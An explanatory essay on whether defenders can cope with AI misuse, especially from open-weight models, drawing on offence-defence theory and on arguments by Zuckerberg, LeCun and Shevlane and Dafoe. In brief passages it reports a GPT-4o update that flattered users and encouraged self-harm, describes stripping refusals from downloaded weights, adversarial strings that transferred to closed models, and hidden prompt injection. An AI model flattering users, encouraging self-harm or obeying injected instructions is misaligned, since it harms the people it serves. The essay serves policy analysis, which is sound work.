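# Whether defence against AI misuse works when no single party is responsible for defending

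## Misuse, defenders and open weights

AI misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. Criminals use AI to write scam messages and imitate voices over the phone, attackers can use it to search software for flaws, and a model with enough knowledge of biology might help someone engineer a disease. AI developers try to prevent such uses. When they fail, or when they have published a model for anyone to download and so no longer control it, defence is left to those under attack, including platforms, banks, hospitals, software companies, health ministries and ordinary people. Researchers and companies disagree about how well these defenders will cope once both sides have powerful AI, and much of the debate over publishing models depends on this question.

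That answer may depend on who is defending. Suppose a fraudster posts a fake investment offer on a large social network. The company that runs the network can delete the post and change its software to block copies. That one change protects every user, including those who never heard of the scam. If someone releases an engineered virus, no single party can protect everyone, because scientists have to find a vaccine, manufacturers have to make it, regulators in many countries have to approve it, and thousands of health authorities have to deliver it to people who may not want it.

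Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) drew a similar contrast in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, which asks whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. One party can impose some fixes centrally, such as a change to a website's code, while other fixes need action from many people. One of their examples is the master-key system common in apartment blocks and hotels. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out the master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the system with one that had no master key, which had to be done building by building and required each owner to give up a convenience. Defence can be harder still in biology, because some viruses have no remedy to distribute. They note that HIV, for example, has no vaccine.

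### Kinds of defender and kinds of harm

A *single defender* is one party that can see most attacks on a system and can change that system for all its users. The standard example is a social network. A *central fix* is a protection that one party can apply to everyone at once. *Scattered defenders* are many independent parties, each able to protect only its own part of what is under attack, such as a hospital's computers or a country's population. They may be skilled and well funded, but they lack a view of the whole and the power to change it.

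The harm varies as well. In *catastrophic misuse*, such as the engineered virus, one success could kill very many people or do irreversible damage. *Diffuse misuse*, such as fraud, does small harms to many victims that add up to a large total. The difference matters when judging a defence by its success rate. A spam filter that stops 99 attempts in 100 is decent, and its owner can learn from the one that got through, but the same success rate against attempts to start a pandemic could be a disaster.

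These categories are rough and overlap. A bank is a single defender of its own accounts, since it sees the transactions and can block a suspicious type of payment for all its customers in an afternoon. But it is only one of many scattered defenders against fraud in general, because the fraudster may contact the victim by telephone, win their trust on a messaging service and move the money through a different bank. A software company can write a fix for a flaw in its product, but for some products each customer still has to install it. Some diffuse misuse has no single defender. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of taking a familiar voice as strong evidence of identity, which no company has the power to change.

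### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

The *weights* of an AI model are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model responds to an input. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models that the company published for download. The larger has about 117 billion weights in a file of roughly 65 gigabytes, and anyone who has the file can run the model on a single high-end graphics processor.

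An *open-weight* model has weights that the developer has published so that anyone can download, run and modify them. People often call such models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. Its account of the risks is somewhat more credible because one of the two organisations that wrote it, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes models itself and so has a stake in the subject. The other is Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety.

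The developer of a *closed model* keeps the weights and gives users access through its own service. Every request passes through that service, so the developer can check who its customers are, watch for signs of abuse and ban users. It can refuse requests by training the model to decline them and by putting separate filters on inputs and outputs. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed uses that could support the development of biological weapons, then banned and reported accounts that were misusing Claude and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. The developer can also update the model for everybody or withdraw a version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April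 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version.

The developer of a closed model is a single defender against its misuse, and publishing the weights permanently ends that role. Casper and colleagues compare the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. OpenAI could have stopped distributing the model, but it had no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already had. OpenAI acknowledged at release that it would be unable to add protections or revoke access afterwards.

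The developer of an open-weight model can still publish an improved version, but Tse and colleagues observe that updates work only if downstream developers choose to adopt them, and a person with bad intentions has good reason to keep the old copy. The developer also cannot see what people do with the model or trace an incident back to a user. It cannot ensure that synthetic text, voices and pictures are labelled as AI-made, since anyone running a private copy can leave the label out. Anyone who has downloaded the model can also remove the refusals that its developer trained into it and pass the altered copy to others.

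Closed models can be misused too, because people find ways round their refusals. Tse and colleagues concede that even a closed developer has only a narrow view of what its customers finally do. They also expect misuse of the very largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and modifying those models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Organisations that run open-weight models can add their own filters and monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, Microsoft and NVIDIA hold that a system's risk depends on its use and safeguards as well as its openness. That seems right for a company deploying a model in good faith, but it is less reassuring about misuse, because the attacker would have to switch the safeguards on.

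Developers still have good reasons to publish model weights. Outside researchers can test a developer's claims and study the model's internals, which some safety research requires. Hospitals and firms can keep sensitive data on their own premises. Smaller companies can build on the model cheaply, and communities can adapt it to languages that large developers neglect. Defenders can run and modify the model on their own machines while investigating an attack, without waiting for a provider's permission. Open weights help both attackers and defenders, and people disagree about which group they help more.

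### The offence-defence balance

Scholars of war call this comparison the offence-defence balance. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked why states that seek only safety so often frighten one another into arms races and wars. Part of his answer was that it depends on whether attacking or defending is easier. By his definition, the offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He also asked whether a state must spend more or less than one dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. Before 1914 most European decision makers thought attack had the advantage, and they planned for a short war. Instead, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage, and the armies suffered heavy losses in a deadlock that lasted years.

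Later writers applied the offense-defense balance to other kinds of conflict. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, describe it informally as the "relative ease of carrying out and defending against attacks", and writers on AI use the term in nearly the same sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the scientific evidence, refers to the relative advantage between attackers and defenders. It warns that efforts to strengthen defence can shift the balance towards attackers, because a tool that finds software flaws for defenders may also find them for attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe extended the concept to knowledge by asking which side gains more from it. For example, the design of a uranium centrifuge helps a state build a bomb but does not help its neighbour build a better bunker.

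Garfinkel and Dafoe insist that an offence-defence balance exists only relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors, so asking whether AI, or hacking, favours attackers in general misuses the term. Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of science and technology, illustrates this in the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017). Breaking into an information system can be cheap, but using that access to damage machinery in a planned way is far more expensive, because the attacker has to understand the machinery as well as the computers. By her analysis, Stuxnet, the malicious program with which the United States and Israel sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, probably cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran, and it set the Iranian programme back by less than three months. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance and the Character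 of Cyber Conflict* (2025) casts doubt on whether anyone can usefully define a single balance even within cyber conflict. If so, how well defence works against spam is weak evidence about how well it will work against biological viruses, and vice versa.

The balance also depends on how much effort each side makes. If an attacker needs $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, $6 million will not necessarily defeat a defender who has spent $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe show why. A state that can afford a wall along only half its border gets little protection, because an invader can go through the gap. If the state doubles its budget and closes the gap, it gets much more than double the protection.

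They therefore treat the balance as varying with the defender's spending. They measure it as *D*/*A*, where *D* is the defence budget and *A* is the smallest attack budget that gives the attacker a chosen level of expected success. A higher ratio means an easier attack. In the example the ratio is 1/3. If the defender doubled its spending to $2 million and the attacker then needed $10 million, the ratio would fall to 1/5, and the balance would have moved towards defence even though neither side had a new weapon.

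Everything here assumes that the defender invests in defence. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organisations that lag in computer security, points out that an attacker who invests something has the advantage over a defender who invests nothing. A single defender with a lot to lose will usually invest, but some of the defenders will not when there are thousands of them, each acting separately.

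### Where the positions part

People who expect defenders to prevail often cite online platforms, where companies with good AI catch a great deal of abuse. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made this argument in an interview about open models. Critics doubt that the platforms' experience applies elsewhere, because a platform owns the system under attack and can change it at will. It also has money and talent. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that a company like Facebook, with its many AI researchers, would often work out for itself whatever a publication might teach it about defence. A rural clinic or a pensioner with a telephone generally lacks these advantages. People also dispute how well platforms catch abuse.

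People also disagree about what happens when everyone's AI improves. Optimists expect defenders, who have more resources, to use better tools to close the gaps that attackers now exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe's models partly support this, since in some conflicts growth on both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. However, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that some capabilities may favour attack even when the defender has the better model. For example, an excellent system for predicting the behaviour of proteins may fail to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker system.

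A developer that withholds its weights may only delay the public's ability to download a model as capable. The *open-weight lag* is the time between a capability appearing in the best closed model and appearing in a downloadable one. During that lag, a developer can create a *defender-first window*, a period in which chosen defenders have a model before the public does. Sceptics reply that attackers have *substitute access*, meaning they can get a comparable capability elsewhere if this developer withholds its model. They argue that a release should be judged by its *marginal risk*, the harm it adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. OpenAI reasoned along these lines before it published gpt-oss-120b. It modified a copy as an attacker might, tested it on biology, and found that on most of the tests, at least one existing open model performed nearly as well.

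Shevlane and Dafoe distrust the argument that a developer may as well publish because somebody else soon will, since every developer can make that argument at the same time. They propose that each developer ask what decision it would want the whole field to adopt. Even if nobody else publishes in the meantime, a delay helps only to the extent that defenders can use the time, and a software company can do more in six months than a country with no vaccine factory.

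## The case that open models favour defenders

People who expect defenders to cope with the misuse of open-weight models rely on two arguments, often without distinguishing them. The stronger-defender argument is that the side with the better AI wins, and that this will usually be the defenders, as on a large social network. The wide-access argument is that the many hospitals, small firms and public bodies that have to defend themselves can do so only with models as good as the attackers'. The two arguments are compatible, but they support different policies.

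### The stronger defender

Mark Zuckerberg made the stronger-defender argument in *Mark Zuckerberg*, an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, when Meta was releasing its Llama 3 models for download. He began with Meta's own networks, where the company had sorted harmful behaviour into 18 or 19 categories and built AI systems to identify it.

Zuckerberg thought some of these harms were easier to fight than others because the people responsible adapt less. His example was hate speech, since "people aren't getting better at being racist". Meta's systems could therefore improve faster than the abuse did, though he still wanted them, among other things, to remove fewer posts that they should have left alone. States that interfere in elections are much harder to stop. They have a goal and modern technology, and when Meta blocks one technique, they study what it did and come back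 with another. Zuckerberg called this an arms race and thought Meta was winning it at the time, though he gave no measurements.

He then applied the lesson to computer security. Someone who could travel back a year or two, knowing all the security holes found since, could break into almost any system, and a very capable AI might have much the same advantage. Zuckerberg proposed spreading AI widely, so that the systems under attack improve along with the attackers' tools. Patel asked whether, if somebody used an open model to make a bioweapon, the rest of the world would simply develop vaccines very fast. Zuckerberg replied with an example from software, saying that a person with a weaker AI will succeed less often against a system that a stronger AI protects.

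Patel asked how anyone could know that the stronger AI wins in every domain, and whether it would with bioweapons. Zuckerberg said he did not know that it always does. He thought concern about bioweapons made sense and suggested keeping certain knowledge out of a model's training. He also accepted that a sufficiently bad actor could be a risk if nobody had another AI to balance them and understand the threat. Earlier, Patel had described a future model that could look at a failed smallpox sample and explain what to change, and Zuckerberg had agreed that some people would try to strip out such a model's safeguards once they had the weights. Zuckerberg therefore claimed only that the stronger AI wins in content moderation and computer security, and he left biology open.

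If everyone can download the same open model, it is unclear why the defender's AI should be the stronger one. In a July 2024 essay reported by TIME, Zuckerberg argued that when everyone has "similar generations of models", governments and institutions with more compute, the processing power on which models run, can check bad actors who have less. Defenders would then win by running the same model more, which is plausible for some work. A large company can have a model examine every new post, or go through all of its code many times, while an attacker with one rented machine has to choose where to look. Zuckerberg kept to this view in his August 2026 essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*, and added that defenders will sometimes have more advanced models as well.

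Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a different reason in an interview with TIME in January 2024. He said society could try to keep AI secret, or it could open the technology up so that it progresses as fast as possible and the bad guys "always trail behind". He preferred the second option and described the result as "my good AI against your bad AI". When he compared the good AIs to police and armies, the interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if models were open. LeCun replied that many Americans own extremely powerful weapons even though the police have a legal monopoly on force. Asked whether that was going well, he said guns were a much bigger danger to people in North America than AI.

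His reply does not really answer the objection. Faster progress keeps attackers behind only if defenders use it sooner or better, and an attacker can download a new model on the day it comes out. LeCun may be relying on the fact that far more people will build useful things on open models than harmful ones. That would help a great deal against fraud or spam, but less if a handful of capable people can do enormous damage.

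LeCun also thought the danger itself was small. He cited a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which he said found that the systems of early 2024 did not make it easier to come up with recipes for bioweapons, though he called future systems "a different story". He has not become more worried since leaving Meta. In a speech at the United Nations, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, he called the dangers of AI-assisted hacking and bioweapon recipes "very widely overstated" and likened limits on access to restricting the printing press in the fifteenth century.

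### Equipping everyone else

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, is the best-known statement of the argument for wide access. Its first 25 signatories included Meta, Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that three leading developers of closed models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had not signed. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX signed later, and by 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 companies and organisations as signatories. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply.

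Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, read the letter as an attempt to prevent the US government from banning or limiting open-weight models. Most of the letter concerns economics: cheaper models, more competition, and customers who do not depend on one provider. Many signatories sell chips, cloud computing or products built on open models, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. Some are security companies, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which gives the passages on defence a little more weight, although these companies also have a commercial interest because they sell to defenders.

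The signatories accept that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models with "comparable capabilities" to detect, simulate and respond to threats.

Simulated attacks show the need most clearly. A hospital's security team can have a model try to break into its network to learn how an attacker would get in. If the model is much weaker than the attacker's, the test will miss holes that the attacker then finds. If the two models are equally good, the hospital should do better, because its team can give its model the network plans, the passwords and the source code of its own programs, which the attacker usually has to work out from outside. The letter does not make this argument explicitly, but it is probably the best reason to think that equal models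 could favour the defender in computer security.

The signatories also argue that open models let many teams find and fix vulnerabilities, and they cite the history of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and improve. Zuckerberg had made the same comparison when speaking to Patel, saying that an improvement to open-source software can spread beyond one company's products to banks, hospitals and government systems. In his 2026 essay he argued that giving people cybersecurity capabilities is how society secures "the long tail of systems", the many small ones that no large company looks after. He said that Hugging Face had recently relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities during a security incident. He expects that AI will eventually make most of the world's code verifiably secure.

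Some people with no stake in the business also think open models help defenders. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, interviewed Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group. Lane called Zuckerberg "annoyingly out of touch on his best day" but thought that shared access to open systems matters for protection when AI can be used to hack voting systems and the infrastructure that pays out benefits.

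The letter also claims that outside researchers will make the models themselves safer by finding weaknesses and developing safeguards. The comparison with open-source software supports this claim less well. When a volunteer fixes a flaw in the software that runs websites, every site that installs the fix is safer, and an attacker gains nothing by keeping the old version on his own computer. But an attacker who misuses a model runs it himself, so he can keep using the old version. The history of open source therefore gives some support for using open models to repair other software, but very little for expecting scrutiny to make a published model hard to misuse.

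Supporters of wide access also have to explain why defenders need the weights, since a developer could give hospitals access to a closed model through its own service, perhaps at a discount. The signatories cite both cost and control, and control is valuable to a security team that handles confidential material. For a small clinic that will never modify a model, a closed service that somebody else maintains might be more useful.

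### Being ahead and being equal

The two arguments conflict over what a release does. The stronger-defender argument depends on the defender staying ahead of the attacker, and publishing a model tends to narrow the gap between them. If a bank published its best fraud-detection model, fraudsters could test their messages against it in private until some got through. The bank would then need another advantage, such as its access to customers' transactions or enough compute to run several more checks. In the wide-access argument, narrowing the gap is the aim, at least for defenders who would otherwise fall behind.

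One could give everyone a good open model and keep a better one for the most important defenders. But somebody has to withhold the better model from everyone else and decide who counts as an important defender. People who fear a few companies controlling AI can accept this arrangement only if it is brief.

Zuckerberg makes both arguments in his 2026 essay. He writes that society protects itself by ensuring that its defenders always have more power and resources than the people they restrain. He also writes that one person with superintelligence for hacking, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could break into almost anything, but that all systems would become more secure than they are today if everyone had it. He compares this with the law, arguing that one person with a superintelligent lawyer could win cases they deserved to lose, but that the courts would become fairer than they are now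 if everyone had one.

The comparison with the courts overlooks that equally good lawyers produce fairer results because the rest of the system is built to turn their arguments into a decision. A court has a judge and fixed procedures, and both parties know that they are in a dispute. When a hacker attacks a hospital, there is no judge or agreed procedure, and the hospital may not know that it is under attack. Whether equal tools make the hospital safer depends on whether it can find and fix its security holes before the hacker uses them. Zuckerberg says that widely deployed AI would "help harden and update every system". He may be right, but this is a prediction about software and the people who maintain it, and equal access alone does not establish it.

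His practical proposals lean towards giving defenders a head start. He wants the leading AI companies to give the government intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a new model saved before its training has finished, so that engineers can find and patch flaws before the public gets the model. He also wants the companies to commit technical resources to hardening critical infrastructure. He intends the head start to cause the public almost no delay. It would help the operators of a power grid more than a rural clinic, which would get the model at the same time as the attackers.

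### What each argument needs beyond a platform

For the stronger-defender argument to work outside a platform, the defender's AI has to stand between the attacker and the victim, as Meta's does when someone uploads a post. A police force may have far more compute than a fraudster and still not hear his phone call to a pensioner.

For defenders to benefit, extra compute must also give them extra protection. It clearly does when the work is reading posts or searching code. It helps much less when the slow part of defence is running a clinical trial, building a factory or persuading a small business to install an update. Defenders with a hundred times the attackers' compute could still have to wait for people to do these things.

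How much failure is tolerable also matters. Zuckerberg told Patel that the weaker attacker "will succeed less", which is enough for spam and most other diffuse misuse. Andrea Miotti, executive director of the AI safety campaign group Control AI, told TIME in 2024 that with catastrophic dangers the offence needs to get lucky only once. Experience with content moderation gives little reason to expect a defence that never fails.

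Finally, the argument holds only if the party with more compute is on the side of the people under attack. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, objected in the same article that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent". He expected authoritarian states to repurpose models like Llama, and he thought AI-powered attacks were far more dangerous for countries with young institutions and few resources. A ministry in a poor country is weaker than a hostile state's hackers, so by Zuckerberg's reasoning it should expect to lose to them.

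The argument for wide access depends on a great many ordinary defenders acting, not on a single dominant one. Each organisation must have somebody who can run the model, understand what it finds and get the repair done. Attackers take up the work because they are interested and able, whereas defenders include everyone with something to lose, even people who have never thought about security. If only the well-run organisations use the new models, attackers can move on to the others. Defenders also have to gain more than attackers from the same model, or giving it to both sides will leave defenders no better off.

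The argument is most convincing when attackers already have a comparable model, whether by stealing one, getting round a closed model's refusals or downloading one from another developer. Publishing another then gives them little, while it may equip thousands of defenders who had nothing as good. But if attackers have no comparable model, publication gives the same new capabilities to both sides. The signatories' point that defenders need to match attackers' capabilities is then no reason to publish, since the release would create most of the threat. Much therefore depends on whether attackers already have a substitute, which the signatories assume when they describe in the letter a world where attackers use advanced AI.

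### Concentrated AI as a danger in itself

Some supporters of open models would want them even if they made misuse somewhat worse, because they fear a world in which a few institutions control the best AI. Zuckerberg told Patel that concentrated AI could be as dangerous as widespread AI. He worried a lot about an untrustworthy actor, whether a hostile government or a company, having a super-strong AI. LeCun went further in a March 2024 podcast interview with Fridman (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He said that concentration of power through proprietary systems was a bigger danger than everything else, because a small number of companies would control what people read and learn.

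In August 2026 Zuckerberg moved closer to LeCun's position. He told Axios, in *Zuckerberg*, that centralisation worried him more than any specific risk others were discussing. In an essay the same day, he called AI companies training powerful models and keeping them for themselves "the most dangerous scenario" for human control of AI, because no other system could check theirs.

The July letter makes a more practical case. It argues that outsiders cannot always detect when a closed model has failed or been broken into, and that if most of the economy depends on a few such models, each is a single point of failure. Zuckerberg argued in a 2024 essay that most technology companies could not stop China from stealing their models' weights, so a world of closed models would leave the best AI with a few large companies and America's adversaries, while universities and small businesses went without.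 Miotti replied in TIME that Zuckerberg's "solution is to just give it to them for free". That is a fair reply to the argument about theft, but it does not address the risk of everyone depending on the same few suppliers.

This argument is a reason to accept some misuse in order to avoid something worse, but it doesn't show that defenders will succeed against misuse. It could be sound even if open models helped attackers on balance. Whether it supports publishing a particular model depends on how much publication would spread power. A hospital with its own copy of a model no longer depends on a provider's prices or permission. But Zuckerberg also argues that institutions with more compute get much more out of the same model, and he counts on this advantage to restrain criminals. If he is right, publishing the weights still leaves the largest companies and governments far ahead of everyone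 else, which is close to the inequality he fears.

His remedy in the essay is for Meta and other companies to build a lot of computing capacity and devote most of it to individuals' goals, which would make individuals depend on those companies' data centres. Lane objected in the interview with Chan and Ortutay that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems it designed, even fully open ones, and he wanted as many competitors as possible. Platformer, a technology newsletter, objected more fundamentally that the essay redefines AI safety as a question of who holds power, when people also need to know whether anyone can control the systems.

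### Meta's position from 2024 to 2026

Meta has never promised to publish every model, and Zuckerberg told Patel in April 2024 that it would keep one back if the model's capabilities changed in kind and release seemed irresponsible. He proposed judging a model by whether it would do harmful things that Meta could not mitigate. This condition is stricter for open models than for closed ones, because a developer can do little about an open model after releasing it. In his July 2024 essay, Zuckerberg was far more confident and promised that open-source AI would make the world "more prosperous and safer".

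A year later Zuckerberg sounded more cautious. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of 30 July 2025, he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, Nolan (2025) took this as a sign that the company might scale back its releases. The statement is compatible with what Zuckerberg had told Patel, but Meta published no new open-weight language model for 16 months after Llama 4.

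Meta returned on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, which it released alongside Zuckerberg's essay. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), Meta distilled the model from its larger Muse, meaning it used the larger model to train the smaller one. Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, or weights, and suits people who want to run a model on their own machines.

Muse Glimmer is also well behind Meta's best model. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) gave it 35 on an index that combines many tests of ability, against 57 for Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta then offered only as a closed model. An attacker using Muse Glimmer on Meta's platforms would therefore have faced a stronger AI, as the stronger-defender argument requires, but only because Meta had not released the stronger model's weights. Three downloadable models from other developers scored between 36 and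 38, so Muse Glimmer probably added little to what attackers could already get, although a general index is a poor measure of how much a model helps with any particular kind of misuse. Axios reported that Meta also planned to open the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, which would narrow the gap considerably unless Meta had a better model by then.

The August essay is still tentative on biology. Zuckerberg calls for "additional humility" because there are few precedents. He notes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a significant problem, perhaps because there is less money in it than in hacking. He writes that "we should adjust our strategy" if harmful examples begin to emerge. But if the first example is an engineered disease, it could already be a catastrophe. He also proposes two government measures that no AI developer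 can take on its own: limiting the production and distribution of dangerous materials, which he expects to be easier to control than knowledge, and speeding up the approval of new treatments.

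## The case that some threats leave no one able to impose a defence

People who doubt that defenders will cope can accept nearly everything Zuckerberg says about Meta's own networks. They argue that an engineered virus or a cloned voice on the phone attacks something no company runs, so a good defence may reach too few people in time, or nobody may be able to find one. Shevlane and Dafoe developed this argument in 2020, when the model in dispute was GPT-2.

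### What each side gains from publication

When OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it held back the weights of the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and product reviews. Critics answered with arguments from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually warn the software's maker and then publish. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt a version of GPT-2 and released it to show that holding it back was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe thought the critics were borrowing conclusions from a field where defence is comparatively easy.

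They proposed judging a publication by how much it adds to what attackers and defenders can each do. Publishing a technique gives attackers little if they would soon discover it themselves or learn it from one another, and the same goes for defenders. The effect also depends on whether readers can use what they read. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without a lot of money and expertise.

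The people who gain most are therefore skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to have produced it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". For model weights, it includes the many people who can run a model but could not afford to train one. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that the largest of Meta's Llama 2 models cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train. Running it on a 750-word prompt cost at most about 6 cents.

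An attacker who has the knowledge and can use it may need nothing else. For a defence to work, somebody must also look for a remedy, an effective one must exist, and it must reach the people at risk. Shevlane and Dafoe would ask whether a small change could remove the weakness or whether it is fundamental to the system, whether defenders can detect the attack, and whether detecting it is enough to stop or deter it. They would also consider how hard it would be to spread the remedy, which is usually easiest when one party can impose a central fix.

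All of these factors together make a reasonable case for publishing a software flaw once its maker has had time to prepare a patch. The maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically. On a website, the fix can take effect at once. Flaws are also plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries, so attackers may well find one without reading about it.

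The master-key weakness had a remedy too, but it could not be spread cheaply. The researcher who published the weakness came from computer security, where publication tends to prompt repairs, and locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible. For pathogens, there may be no remedy to spread. Research that explains how to make a virus might also help someone develop a treatment, and Shevlane and Dafoe accept that this could favour publication if the treatment would follow within a reasonable time. Such research does not help much with viruses that resist vaccination.

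Nuclear enrichment is Shevlane and Dafoe's clearest case. If scientists had published the details in the 1960s, countries like India and Pakistan would have found it easier to destroy each other's cities but hardly any easier to protect their own. Shevlane and Dafoe add that nuclear weapons can also deter attacks, because an attacker risks retaliation. But deterrence requires knowing whom to retaliate against, and a state is much easier to identify than a person who has released a virus or made an anonymous telephone call.

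### Weaknesses in ordinary life

Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to be harder to defend against, on average, than software flaws, because AI so often imitates people. A system that speaks or writes like a person can take a person's place in a phone call or an email exchange. It may then exploit an ordinary social habit, such as the trust in a familiar voice that let criminals impersonate a chief executive. Most people would be worse off without this habit. Some researchers suggested simply warning the public about machine-written text, but Shevlane and Dafoe replied that constant suspicion is a burden and can lead people to distrust true information as well.

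Automatic detection has limits, even though a model that produces fakes can also help to recognise them. A team at the University of Washington built a model called Grover to write fake news and to detect it. When the team used the detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of the new articles. An attacker with a copy of the detector could filter his own output in the same way. For telephone fraud, even a very good detector would have to listen to people's calls, would need a lot of computing power, and would sometimes flag honest callers.

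Shevlane and Dafoe single out Facebook as the exception, since it would probably reach the relevant insight on its own. This helps Facebook's users but is a poor argument for publishing, because Facebook would gain little from publication while less capable attackers might gain a great deal.

Outside the platform, different parties usually hold the advantages that Facebook combines. A telephone company carries a fraudster's cloned voice but cannot check every call without mass surveillance. The firm that receives the call can change its own rules for approving payments, but it probably has no AI researchers and cannot protect the next firm on the fraudster's list. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, treat society as a whole as the defender. They argue that exploiting an existing weakness typically takes less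 coordination than comprehensive defence. This is plausible, but they do not measure it, and they accept that the same AI system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another.

The best reply from supporters of wide access is that defenders have a Goldilocks zone too. A hospital with a competent security team might never develop a good model but could use one very well, so publication would help it far more than it helps Facebook. Whether publication helps defenders overall then depends on how many of them resemble the hospital, and on whether a hospital can fix the threat itself.

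Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make security worse in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer security. They left out the benefits of openness unrelated to security, such as economic growth and better medicine, so they would not treat a bad result on their criteria as sufficient reason to withhold a model.

### Why open-source software may be a poor guide

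Seger and colleagues applied this reasoning to open models three years later. They accept that publishing software and disclosing its flaws often helps defenders more than attackers, but they doubt this will hold for highly capable AI models, because flaws in a model are harder to fix.

Developers do not understand the inner workings of advanced models well, so they may be unable to find the source of a failure. Some faults come from the training data and may be impossible to remove entirely. Others come from how language models work. For example, a model cannot reliably distinguish its user's instructions from instructions an attacker has hidden in a document, and developers cannot fix this with a quick patch.

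Publishing one model can also expose others to attack. Seger and colleagues describe researchers who used the weights of two open models to generate strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same method worked against GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights the researchers did not have. The developer of a closed model can at least respond to such an attack for all its users at once.

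People also have less reason to install repairs to a model than updates to ordinary software. An ordinary update usually protects the person who installs it, yet Seger and colleagues report that downstream developers and users fail to install patches more often than not. A safety update to a model often removes a capability, so someone who uses an image generator to make nude art, for instance, has a reason to keep the old version. These problems affect repairs to a model, not the use of a model to repair other software.

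Seger and colleagues call their conclusion tentative, because the balance between attack and defence varies with the model, its use and which parts the developer releases, and because new defences may appear. They are less cautious when they summarise Shevlane and Dafoe's 2020 paper, which they say argues that publication will probably favour attackers as models become more capable. That paper claimed only that publication would favour attackers in many cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would.

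They also discuss an important objection, that few people have the skill and computing power to modify a highly capable model. They expect this protection to weaken as more people learn the techniques and as the techniques become cheaper. An attacker looking for a single serious flaw in a power grid's software might also need to run the model only a few times. This answers the point about computing power fairly well, but it is less convincing about everything else an attacker has to do after the model has given its answer, which in biology means months of laboratory work.

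### A world with no matching defence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an extreme version of this worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough to make one. Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would have had the same idea. Governments could have closed physics departments and confiscated batteries, but they could not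 have rid the world of glass and metal. Sooner or later, extortionists, nihilists and curious people would have destroyed many cities.

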